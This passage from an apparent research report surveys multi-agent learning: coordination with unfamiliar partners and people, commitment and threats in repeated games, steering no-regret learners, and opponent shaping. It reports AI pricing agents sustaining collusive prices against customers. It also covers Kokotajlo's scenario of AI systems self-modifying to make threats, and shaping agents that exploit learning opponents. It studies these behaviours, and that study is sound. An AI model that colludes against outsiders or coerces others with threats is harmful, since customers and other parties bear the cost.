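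In real use, separate designers would also write their own code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 implementations of Other-Play on Yokai, a cooperative card game that tests memory. Eleven learned to play well enough to compare. Their agents scored 4.89 with agents from the same implementation and 4.85 with agents from other implementations, so the coding details made no measurable difference.

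### More randomness instead of symmetries

Stronger regularisation can also help separately trained agents play well together, without a list of symmetries. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary PPO agents to play Hanabi. Raising the weight on the bonus for random play from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 with two players and from 3.57 to 24.28 with three. Self-play scores barely changed. After training, the agents always played their most likely action, which removed the randomness that the bonus had encouraged.

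Forkel and colleagues also proved that with a strong enough bonus, an idealised learner reaches the same policies from every starting point. Relabelling the game therefore cannot change these policies, so they cannot depend on an arbitrary code.

The method can also settle on bad policies. In one example, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off as a signal to Bob, who then guesses the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one, and either player can instead end the game for 1 point. The light allows two opposite codes, and if Alice and Bob use different ones, Bob always guesses wrong. Alice can avoid this by giving up 3 points to show Bob the animal, which leaves the pair with 7, and agents trained with the strong bonus do learn this. If showing the animal loses the pair 8 points, a correct guess still leaves them with 2. But Bob plays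 partly at random and may guess wrong, so Alice learns to end the game for 1 point. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so strong that the agents could hardly learn.

### Cooking with people

Most tests with people use Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. In the version from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it on a plate for 20 points.

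Carroll and colleagues explain why self-play suits competition better than cooperation. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's mistake can only help an agent that has planned for the worst. In a cooperative game, an agent that expects its partner to play well can choose a plan that scores 8 if the partner does its part but only 1 if it does not.

Some agents trained with copies of themselves, and others trained in a small population that learned together. Both kinds did very well when paired with themselves and much worse when paired with a network that imitated recorded human players. A third kind trained as an approximate best response to a separate imitation network. In a study where 60 people played with the agents, the third kind scored higher than the other two in three of five kitchen layouts and about as well as the better of them in the other two.

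In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots and waited for soup while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they expected everyone to walk in the same direction and kept bumping into people who did not. The gap was smaller with people than with the imitation network. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the agents' habits, which the network could not do.

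### A best response to many partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the imitation network with a varied population. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, and save each one at the start of training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end.
2. Freeze these 96 policies and train a new agent as a best response to partners drawn from them at random.

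Agents trained in separate runs develop different habits, and earlier copies of those agents stand in for less skilled players. These partners are frozen, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The early copies made a large difference. When paired with a network that imitated human play, the full method delivered 10.6 soups per game, against 4.7 when the researchers trained the agent with only the finished partners. When paired with partners that moved at random, it delivered 8.6, against 1.0.

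In a study with 114 people, agents trained by fictitious co-play scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a human model, as in Carroll and colleagues' method. The participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agents as partners, although those agents were trained without human data.

Later methods improved on it by choosing the partners or the kitchens more carefully. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), describes CoMeDi, which trains each new partner to work well with itself but badly with the earlier ones. In their user study, only CoMeDi scored higher with people than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045).

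Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They trained a population by self-play across many computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with that population in such kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what would happen next, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. In two kitchens, 73 people scored higher with this agent than with agents trained by fictitious co-play, CoMeDi or three other methods, and rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in those two kitchens, though most of the other agents had.

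In a simpler game where two agents must meet at the same goal, agents trained by self-play across many layouts did well on new layouts, but they scored only about half as much as agents trained with the full method when the partner was also new. Training on varied layouts therefore did not stop agents from forming habits that new partners did not share.

### Adversaries that refuse to cooperate

AlphaStar's exploiters improved its main agents by attacking their weaknesses. But in a cooperative game, an adversary that tries to lower its partner's reward can stop cooperating, and the partner learns nothing useful.

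Suppose a learner picks A or B, and its partner picks C, D or E. Both players earn 1 for A–C or B–D, and nothing for A–D or B–C. If the partner picks E, both players lose 1 whatever the learner does. An adversary will always pick E, so the learner has no reason to prefer A or B. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call the adversary's behavior self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*.

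Their remedy is to require that the adversary's policy be a best response to at least one policy the learner could play. E is never a best response, so the rule excludes it. D is a best response to B, so the adversary may play D against a learner who always picks A. This pushes the learner to pick A and B half the time each, which earns it an average of 0.5 with any partner the rule allows. In a two-player zero-sum game the rule changes nothing, because harming the opponent as much as possible is already a best response.

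Rational Policy Gradient enforces the rule by giving the adversary a private training partner, the manipulator. The adversary learns only to maximize its score with the manipulator. The manipulator plays so that the adversary learns habits that will score badly with the learner.

In Overcooked's smallest kitchen, an older method for producing incompatible agents gave pairs in which each agent scored 240 with a copy of itself, but the two scored only 1.25 together. Videos showed them standing in front of the plates to block their partner. With the new rule, agents scored 240 both with their copies and with each other, which suggests that this kitchen has few truly incompatible ways to play. The rule also produced a more informative adversary, which played sensibly but walked around the kitchen in the opposite direction. A self-play agent that scored 240 with its copy scored only 4.6 with this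 adversary.

### Partners and policies written as code

*POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to create the training partners. The model describes different styles of play, such as specialising in carrying onions, and writes a program for each. It checks in recorded games whether each program plays as described, and a second model suggests corrections. A new agent then trains with the frozen programs, most often with those it does worst with.

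The researchers scripted partners and tested the agents with them in four games. The table shows each agent's average score in Overcooked with the scripted partner it did worst with.

| Training population | Score with worst partner |
|---|---|
| PopGen | 31.2 |
| CoMeDi | 11.2 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0 |
| Self-play agents | 0 |

PopGen's result varied widely across its five runs, with a standard deviation of 44.6. The populations made by self-play and fictitious co-play consisted mostly of agents that fetched onions, so the agents trained with them never learned to fetch onions and were useless with a partner who didn't fetch them either. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier success of fictitious co-play with people, since separate runs may produce more variety in some setups than in others.

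Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, skip the population. They give a language model two hours to write and test a policy as a program, with the goal of working well with partners that other models have written independently. The model can test its program only with copies. In Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game, these are the average scores over six kitchens:

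| Method | Score with own copy | Score with other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious co-play | 58 | 16 |
| Code by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

When the researchers instead asked for the highest score when playing with a copy, the stronger models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores.

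Models trained on similar text may share assumptions about sensible play, much as two people might both choose the leftmost lever. The result is no less useful for that, but the programs are not strangers in the sense of the lever game. Memorised solutions probably explain little of the result, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens and the programs also worked together in two new ones.

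### Simulated partners and real people

A small human study in Hanabi supports Other-Play. In Overcooked, people scored higher with agents trained on a human model, by fictitious co-play, or by later methods that vary partners or kitchens. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a 40-person study in which its training method also helped, although scores with people were generally lower than scores between agents. The evidence for the strong randomness bonus, Rational Policy Gradient, PopGen and the coding agents comes only from simulated partners.

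Simulated partners can be misleading even when they imitate people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared recorded human games in three Overcooked kitchens with games played by imitation networks. The networks reproduced only some of the behavior seen in the human games.

Chirra and colleagues found in Hanabi that the usual test can differ greatly from human play. In place of people, they paired agents with bots trained on records of human games and with a bot that follows a published set of human conventions.

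| Agent | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Bot with human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| PPO, strong randomness bonus | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the conventions in writing | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| PPO guided by GPT-6 Astra's code | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The strong randomness bonus made cross-play almost perfect but did not clearly improve play with either stand-in. Agents trained with it agree on a way of playing that people do not use. The last agent learned by self-play with an extra reward for matching the actions of a program written from the conventions, and it did well in all three tests.

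### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of Europe. Only one can win outright, but a player usually needs others' support to advance. In the "no-press" version, the players cannot talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from moves that everyone reveals at the same time. A player can have more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in a turn, which is too many to compute an exact best response.

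*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) approximates a best response by sampling. The program draws candidate orders from its current policy, along with several guesses at what the other six players will do. A value network scores the position each combination leads to, and the program plays the candidate with the highest average score. A new network then learns to imitate these improved choices, and the process repeats. The program started from a network trained on human games and beat earlier programs, but the tests did not include human players.

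In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, without human data. It became superhuman in a two-player version of the game, where an equilibrium policy is safe against any opponent. In the seven-player game, an agent trained the same way did badly among agents that had started from human data. The researchers took this as strong evidence that Diplomacy, like the lever game, has several incompatible equilibria, and that self-play alone may not reach the one people use. This evidence comes from games with agents that had learned from human data rather than with human players.

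### A penalty for departing from human play

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) kept self-play but tied it to human behaviour. They first trained a network τ to imitate human games. During self-play, each player then maximises

E[Q(a)] − λ · KL(π, τ)

where Q(a) is the expected value of action a, and KL measures how far the policy π has moved from τ. The solution is

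π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

This is the magnet from regularised self-play, with human play instead of an equal mixture as the reference. The agent plays an action that people almost never choose only if the action has a large advantage. A very large λ gives pure imitation, including people's mistakes, and a λ near 0 gives an ordinary best response.

In the matching game from the first section, suppose that people pick A 80 percent of the time and a match gives a reward of 10. Ordinary self-play may settle on B, which earns an average of only 2 with people. When λ is 10, two agents that learn together end up picking A about 90 percent of the time wherever they start, and each earns 7.4 with people. When λ is 1, the penalty is too weak, and agents that start near B can stay there.

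The penalty helps in Diplomacy because the agent plans against opponents who behave roughly as people do, so its responses suit the players it will meet. Its own moves also stay close to those that people can read and support. A best response to the imitation network alone would be riskier because it would exploit the network's errors, as the poker responses in the last section did.

People differ in how carefully they play, so the agent assumes a range of values of λ for the other players. It uses a small λ for its own moves, which lets it play better than the people it learned from.

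The researchers entered two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both versions had a higher average score than every other participant who played more than two games. Averages over a few games are noisy, but the two versions also ranked first and third in an Elo model, which accounts for opponents' strength.

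## When does committing or reciprocating pay more than best-responding?

So far, this report has treated the other players as fixed, or as changing for reasons unrelated to the agent. But they often change in response to the agent, since they can watch it, learn from it or retaliate. An agent that plans for this can earn more than one that best-responds to how the others are playing now.

### Committing to a worse move

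Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses the following game. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up earns player 1 one point more than Down whatever player 2 does, so Up is always player 1's best response. Player 2 can work this out and picks Left, so both get 1. But if player 1 commits to Down and player 2 sees it, player 2 prefers Right, and player 1 gets 2.

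Player 1 does even better by committing to a random mix of actions. If player 1 commits to playing Down 51 percent of the time, Right earns player 2 an average of 0.51 and Left earns 0.49, so player 2 still picks Right. Player 1 then averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. If player 1 plays each action exactly half the time, player 2 is indifferent, and player 1 averages 2.5 if player 2 breaks the tie by picking Right.

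Player 2 must see the probabilities before moving but must not see the result of the draw. If player 1 tossed a coin and then publicly committed to the result, player 2 would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and player 1 would average only 1.5.

Game theorists call the player who commits the leader and the other player the follower. The most the leader can earn by committing is the Stackelberg value, which is 2.5 here. The leader's best mixture can be computed easily by solving one linear program for each of the follower's actions. Each program finds the leader's best mixture among those that make that action a best response, and the leader picks the mixture with the highest payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game, the best mixture to commit to is the equilibrium policy, so commitment gains nothing over equilibrium play.

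Conitzer points out that merely announcing Down would not work. Player 1 could always gain a point by switching back to Up, so player 2 would ignore the announcement and play Left.

### Threats in repeated games

Repetition can make cooperation stable without a binding commitment. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, a player compares

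- cooperating forever: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- defecting now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both values by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or equivalently δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7.

The threat is credible because once both players defect in every round, neither gains by cooperating alone. The threat works only if the players don't know which round is last. If they knew, they would defect in that round, since no punishment could follow. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

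The folk theorem generalises this. If the players are patient enough, a repeated game has a Nash equilibrium for every combination of average payoffs that the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. There is therefore an equilibrium in which both players average 3, and another in which one averages 4 and the other 1.5 because the first defects every second round while the other always cooperates. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The theorem does not predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

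### One move or a whole policy

A player who cooperates because of such a threat is still playing a best response to the other player's whole policy, which includes the punishment. Defection is the best response to the other player's current move, and much of the apparent conflict between reciprocity and best-responding comes from confusing the move with the policy. An agent that values only the next reward, or that cannot remember earlier rounds, will learn to defect even against an opponent that would have rewarded cooperation.

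The usual definition of regret also holds the opponent's moves fixed instead of its policy. It compares a player's total with what the best fixed action would have earned against those same moves. Suppose a player defects for 100 rounds against the opponent above. It earns 5 once and then 1 in each of 99 rounds, for a total of 104. Cooperating against those same moves would have earned only 3, so the player has no regret. But if the player had cooperated throughout, the opponent would have cooperated too, and the player would have earned 300.

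Policy regret, which Lyu and Xu (2026) discuss in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, compares the player's total with what a fixed strategy would have earned against an opponent that responds to that strategy. Here, policy regret is at least 196.

By contrast, a player who cooperates for all 100 rounds has an ordinary regret of 200, because defecting against the opponent's 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500 instead of 300. A learner whose average regret shrinks towards zero therefore cannot keep cooperating with this opponent.

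### Steering a learner

Many common learning rules guarantee that average regret shrinks towards zero. One is multiplicative weights, which chooses each action with probability proportional to a weight that grows exponentially with the total payoff the action would have earned so far. An opponent who knows that a player learns this way can take it into account when planning.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild conditions, a leader can earn nearly the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner without announcing its strategy. In Conitzer's game, player 1 can play Down 51 percent of the time in every round. The learner then earns 0.02 less per round from Left than from Right, so a learner with vanishing regret must end up playing Right in almost every round, and player 1 averages close to 2.49.

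In some games the leader can earn even more than the Stackelberg value. This is Deng and colleagues' example, with 0.1 in place of their arbitrarily small bonus for the learner:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0 because the leader gains only if it plays Bottom more than half the time and the learner plays Right, but the learner then prefers Middle. Suppose instead that the learner always plays the action that would have earned the most so far, which is roughly how multiplicative weights behaves, and that the leader plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

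| Rounds | Leader | Learner | Leader's payoff per round | Learner's running totals at the end (Left, Middle, Right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 2 | −450, 0, 0 |

The leader earns 900, an average of 0.9 per round, and this average approaches 1 as the bonus shrinks. Middle would have been the learner's best reply throughout the second half, but its poor payoffs in the first half keep the learner from choosing it. The learner earns 0 overall, and no fixed action would have earned more, so its regret is zero.

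Swap regret, a stricter measure, does capture the loss. It measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Here, playing Middle whenever it played Right would have earned the learner another 450. Deng and colleagues proved that if average swap regret shrinks to zero, the leader cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. The same limit holds in zero-sum games and whenever the learner has only two actions, as in Conitzer's game.

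*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds that a leader's extra earnings can take a very long time to disappear, and that games with private information or several steps need a stronger guarantee. A leader facing several learners may do worse than the theory for one learner suggests. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two no-regret learners in which the leader earns less than the Stackelberg value.

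### Finding the best plan

The plan above was easy to find because the game has only six cells. In general, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a near-optimal plan against multiplicative weights, even if the leader knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. The shortfall is a fixed amount per round, so the total grows with the length of the game. They proved this by encoding a version of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of a set of cities) as a game.

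This is a worst-case result for games in which the number of actions grows with the number of rounds. The leader can still compute the Stackelberg mixture quickly and play it in every round, but earning as much as possible beyond that payoff is hard.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to leaders that can randomise in every round and to a broad class of learners that rarely play actions with much lower total payoffs. Two-player zero-sum games are much easier because the leader can best-respond to the learner's current mixture in each round. This earns at least the value of the game every time, and the learner's low regret prevents any other plan from earning much more on average. Best-responding is therefore close to optimal in these games, and steering the learner matters mainly in general-sum games.

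A leader who doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to discover them through play. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) studies learners that respond to the leader's average past play. In round t, a single move shifts that average by only about 1/t, so the distance the average can travel grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds. A path of length 10 takes roughly 22,000 rounds, and one of length 20 takes about 485 million.

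Their algorithm changes the average in small steps until no small change would help the leader much. The number of rounds grows polynomially with the size of the game but exponentially with the accuracy required, and they prove that the exponential growth is unavoidable. The mixture it finds may also be far from the best one overall. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) cites other 2025 proofs that steering is impossible without certain information about the follower.

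Training algorithms can also learn to influence other agents by trial and error, which the next section covers.

### Testing an exploit can ruin it

The errors in opponent models described earlier came from having too little data about a fixed opponent. If the opponent is learning, even plentiful data can go out of date.

Lyu and Xu illustrate this with a pile of eight stones. Two players take turns removing one or two stones, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent starts by taking two, and the player can then leave four or five. The opponent can win from either position by leaving three, so the player wins only if the opponent makes a mistake there. The opponent becomes less likely to repeat that mistake each time it reaches the same position.

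Suppose the opponent errs 80 percent of the time at first, and each game multiplies that probability by 0.9. The player wins about 66 percent of the first five test games on average, but has only a 47 percent chance of winning the sixth.

More testing gives the player better evidence, but it also gives the opponent more practice. An opponent that sees the results can work out when the player will stop testing and fix its weakness just before the game that counts. Lyu and Xu prove that no stopping rule based only on the results can both be reliable against every such opponent and pick a working strategy when one exists.

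The solution is to keep a score that rises with the evidence that the strategy still wins often enough, and to stop testing when the score reaches a secret random threshold. This requires many more tests than an opponent that never changes would. Cutting the allowed error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent multiplies the number of tests by about ten, rather than about two. The strategy must also keep its advantage for that long.

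Lyu and Xu tried the method on records of 21 people who had played rock-paper-scissors against a bot. The bot counted how often the person repeated a move, switched to the move that beats it, or switched to the move that loses to it. It then played to beat the most frequent choice. The method took over from round 100 and looked for a strategy with at least a 55 percent chance of winning the next round. With 80 rounds for testing, it correctly picked one in 8.81 percent of replays. With 200 rounds, the figure fell to 1.55 percent. The method's first test then lasted 32 rounds instead of 2, which gave the bot more time to learn the strategy. The other methods compared did worse.

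### Pricing agents

Cooperation between players can harm people outside the game. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, model N sellers who repeatedly set prices between 0 and 1 for the same product, which they produce at no cost. The cheapest seller gets all the customers, and sellers tied for the lowest price split them. In a single round, competition drives the price close to 0.

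In repeated play, the sellers can all charge 1 and threaten to charge 0 forever if anyone undercuts them. With five sellers, undercutting gains a seller about 0.8 once and costs it 0.2 in every later round, so it pays only near the end of the game. The same kind of threat sustained cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but here customers pay the highest possible price.

Collina and colleagues consider a seller that replaces its AI agent with a person who sets prices. They model the person as a learner with vanishing regret, which undercuts, just as it would defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and triggers the threat. If the threat is to charge 0, the market price collapses.

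Even if the sellers agree on a milder threat that keeps prices higher after someone undercuts, the market price falls to the order of (1 + ln N)/N when a seller earning no more than the median switches to a no-regret rule. The formula gives 0.33 for 10 sellers and 0.06 for 100. In equilibrium, a seller in the lower half earns at most 2/N per round, and switching cannot earn it noticeably more, because its original policy was a best response. If the market price stayed high, the no-regret seller could earn much more by undercutting, so the price must be low.

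If five sellers switch, the price is at most about 0.09 however the others play. But the price can stay near 1 if only one seller switches and that seller was the most profitable. It can also stay near 1 if the AI agents know who has switched and adjust, because they no longer need to keep that seller's profit low as a deterrent.

These results come from a mathematical model, and real customers don't always buy the cheapest product. Collina and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which prices rose as more sellers used AI agents, which fits the model's general prediction.

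### Making a commitment credible and visible

A commitment changes what others do only if they see it and believe it. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, argue that research on cooperation between AI agents often too readily assumes that both conditions hold. Agents may refuse to reveal their code or parameters for commercial reasons. If a third party vouches for them instead, it might take bribes or use what it knows to profit at their expense.

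Cryptography can prove that a program ran as promised, but in 2023 this made running even a small language model 10 to 20 times slower. Monitoring agents and penalising those that break their commitments takes less computation, but it fails when an agent gains more from a single breach than it loses from the penalty. Sun and colleagues mention a $20 million loss from an exploit of this kind. Several of them work for blockchain organisations, and they recommend blockchain-based commitments.

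They also warn that the leader may take nearly all the gains from cooperation. Agents that learned to propose contracts have done this in experiments. Even in Conitzer's game, player 1's mixed strategy lowers player 2's average payoff from 1 to about 0.5.

### Commitment races

Player 2 in that game therefore has a reason to commit first. If player 2 commits to Left, player 1 can do no better than Up, and both get 1. But if player 1 commits to Down at the same moment, both get 0.

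Player 1 may still want to commit to Down despite the risk that player 2 is also committing. If the chance of that is q, committing gives player 1 an average payoff of 2(1 − q), while playing Up gives 1 against a player 2 who expects it. Committing is therefore better whenever q is below one half.

Kokotajlo (2019) generalises this problem in *The Commitment Races problem*, which concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such agents give in to credible threats and make threats they expect to work, so whichever commits first can control what the other does. Each therefore wants to commit early, before it has learned much about the other, and the resulting commitments can be incompatible.

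In one of the essay's examples, two AI systems modify themselves to punish anyone who makes an unfair demand, but they have different ideas of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have received.

Suppose two systems, A and B, divide 100 units, and A can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each system 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 33 and B about 67. If A commits to refuse less than 50 and B to refuse less than 67, they cannot reach a deal, although both would be better off with either split than with no deal.

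Kokotajlo replies to three objections:

- **Sensible agents would foresee this and make better commitments.** The pressure is to commit before thinking it through, because a late commitment has less influence. Both agents would be better off if they waited and learned more, but each gains by going first.
- **Threats and costly fights are rare among people.** Software can bind itself by changing its own code, which makes commitments easier to keep and to believe. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against or care less about their reputation. And such fights do happen among people, especially where no authority can stop them.
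- **An agent that falls for this argument would fall for many other "act now" arguments and be too incompetent to do harm.** Kokotajlo hopes so but would not count on it.

An agent could instead become known for never giving in to threats, which would remove the reason to threaten it. But this policy is also a commitment, and it works only if others learn of it before they commit themselves. The argument is informal, and Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big.

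## Can agents be trained to influence how others learn?

Theorists designed the steering plans in the last section knowing how the other player learned. An agent can also find such plans by trial and error. Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on how another agent learns. It began as a response to a failure of ordinary reinforcement learning in games where both players could gain from cooperating.

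### Learners that treat each other as scenery

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in two grid games. Each agent had its own DQN and treated the other as part of the environment. In one game, Gathering, players collect apples that grow back after a delay. They can also fire a beam, which temporarily removes the other player after two hits. Hitting earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps, the agents fired often when apples were scarce and rarely when they were plentiful.

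Learners of this kind sometimes cooperate. In Wolfpack, two wolves get more reward by catching their prey together, and agents with larger networks cooperated more because hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. In Gathering, larger networks made agents more aggressive, because aggression requires aiming a beam, which is harder to learn than peaceful play.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners nearly always end in mutual defection. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 for a lone defector, whose opponent got −3. Over 50 runs, pairs of ordinary policy-gradient learners averaged −1.98 each per round.

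A simplified version shows why. With these payoffs, cooperating always costs a player 1, and the other player's cooperation always brings it 2. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability a if player 2 has just cooperated and b if player 2 has just defected, while player 2 cooperates with probability q in every round. Player 1 then cooperates in a share p = qa + (1 − q)b of the rounds, and the average payoffs are

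V₁ = 2q − p − 2

V₂ = 2p − q − 2

If player 1 takes q as fixed, raising a or b only reduces its reward, so it lowers both. Player 2 gains by raising q only if a − b is more than one half, meaning that player 1 rewards cooperation strongly enough. As a and b fall towards 0, player 2 stops cooperating too.

### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, changes what the agent maximises. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' parameters, an ordinary learner increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent increases

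V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇θ₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step and η is its size. The gradient ∇θ₂V₂ is the direction that raises the opponent's return fastest. Because that direction depends on θ₁, the agent can change its own policy to turn the opponent's step in a useful direction. For small steps, this adds one term to the ordinary update:

η (∇θ₂V₁)ᵀ ∇θ₁∇θ₂V₂

The first gradient measures how much the agent gains from each change in the opponent's parameters. The second measures how the agent's parameters change the opponent's learning step.

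In the simplified game, player 2's only parameter is q. Raising q earns player 1 an extra 2 − (a − b), and player 2's step is proportional to 2(a − b) − 1. Player 1's updates are therefore proportional to

- for a: −q + 2η(2 − a + b)
- for b: −(1 − q) − 2η(2 − a + b)

If all three probabilities start at 0.5 and η is 1, an ordinary learner's updates to a and b are both −0.5, while LOLA's are +3.5 for a and −4.5 for b. With LOLA, player 1 learns tit-for-tat, cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection, so player 2 gains by cooperating.

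Once player 1 plays tit-for-tat and player 2 always cooperates, the update for a is −1 + 2η, where η is the step size. If η is below one half, player 1 starts to cooperate less again, because it now gains less from shaping than it loses by cooperating.

In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, two LOLA agents with exact gradients averaged a reward of −1.06, close to full cooperation. When they estimated the gradients from sampled games, they averaged −1.17.

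The Coin Game tests the same dilemma with neural networks. Two players, red and blue, pick up red and blue coins on a small grid. Any coin earns the player who takes it 1 point, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80 percent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour.

### Where LOLA goes wrong

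LOLA needs the opponent's parameters. When the agents had to estimate them from the opponent's play, the share of collected coins that matched their own colour fell to about 60 percent. The extra term in LOLA's update also contains second derivatives, which are noisy when estimated from samples, and it accounts for only one step of the opponent's learning.

When two LOLA agents train together, each also wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped itself. LOLA can also push players away from stable points where ordinary learners would stay.

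The damage can be large in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1, but if neither swerves, both lose 100. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), a LOLA agent averaged 0.94 against an ordinary learner, because it went straight and the learner learned to swerve. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each, because both tried to force the other to give way, like the players in a commitment race.

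### A whole learning process as one game

M-FOS, a method from Lu and colleagues, does not need the derivative of the opponent's learning rule. It defines a larger game in which each step is a full episode of the original game. At each step, the shaper chooses its policy for the next episode, and its reward is the total reward from that episode. The opponent updates its own policy between episodes. The shaper therefore faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose environment includes the opponent's learning, and it can plan across 100 of the opponent's updates instead of one.

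The table shows average payoffs per round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | Ordinary learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Ordinary learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS | Ordinary learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

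The shaper was trained with both a genetic algorithm and PPO, and these are the better results of the two. The result against LOLA came from the genetic algorithm. The shaper trained with PPO reached only mutual cooperation with LOLA, with each agent scoring about −1.

The ordinary learner scored less against M-FOS than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated. It then kept switching between an exploitative policy and plain defection, and the learner's updates were always too small to keep up. The leader in Deng and colleagues' example also gained by changing its move after the learner had adapted to the old one.

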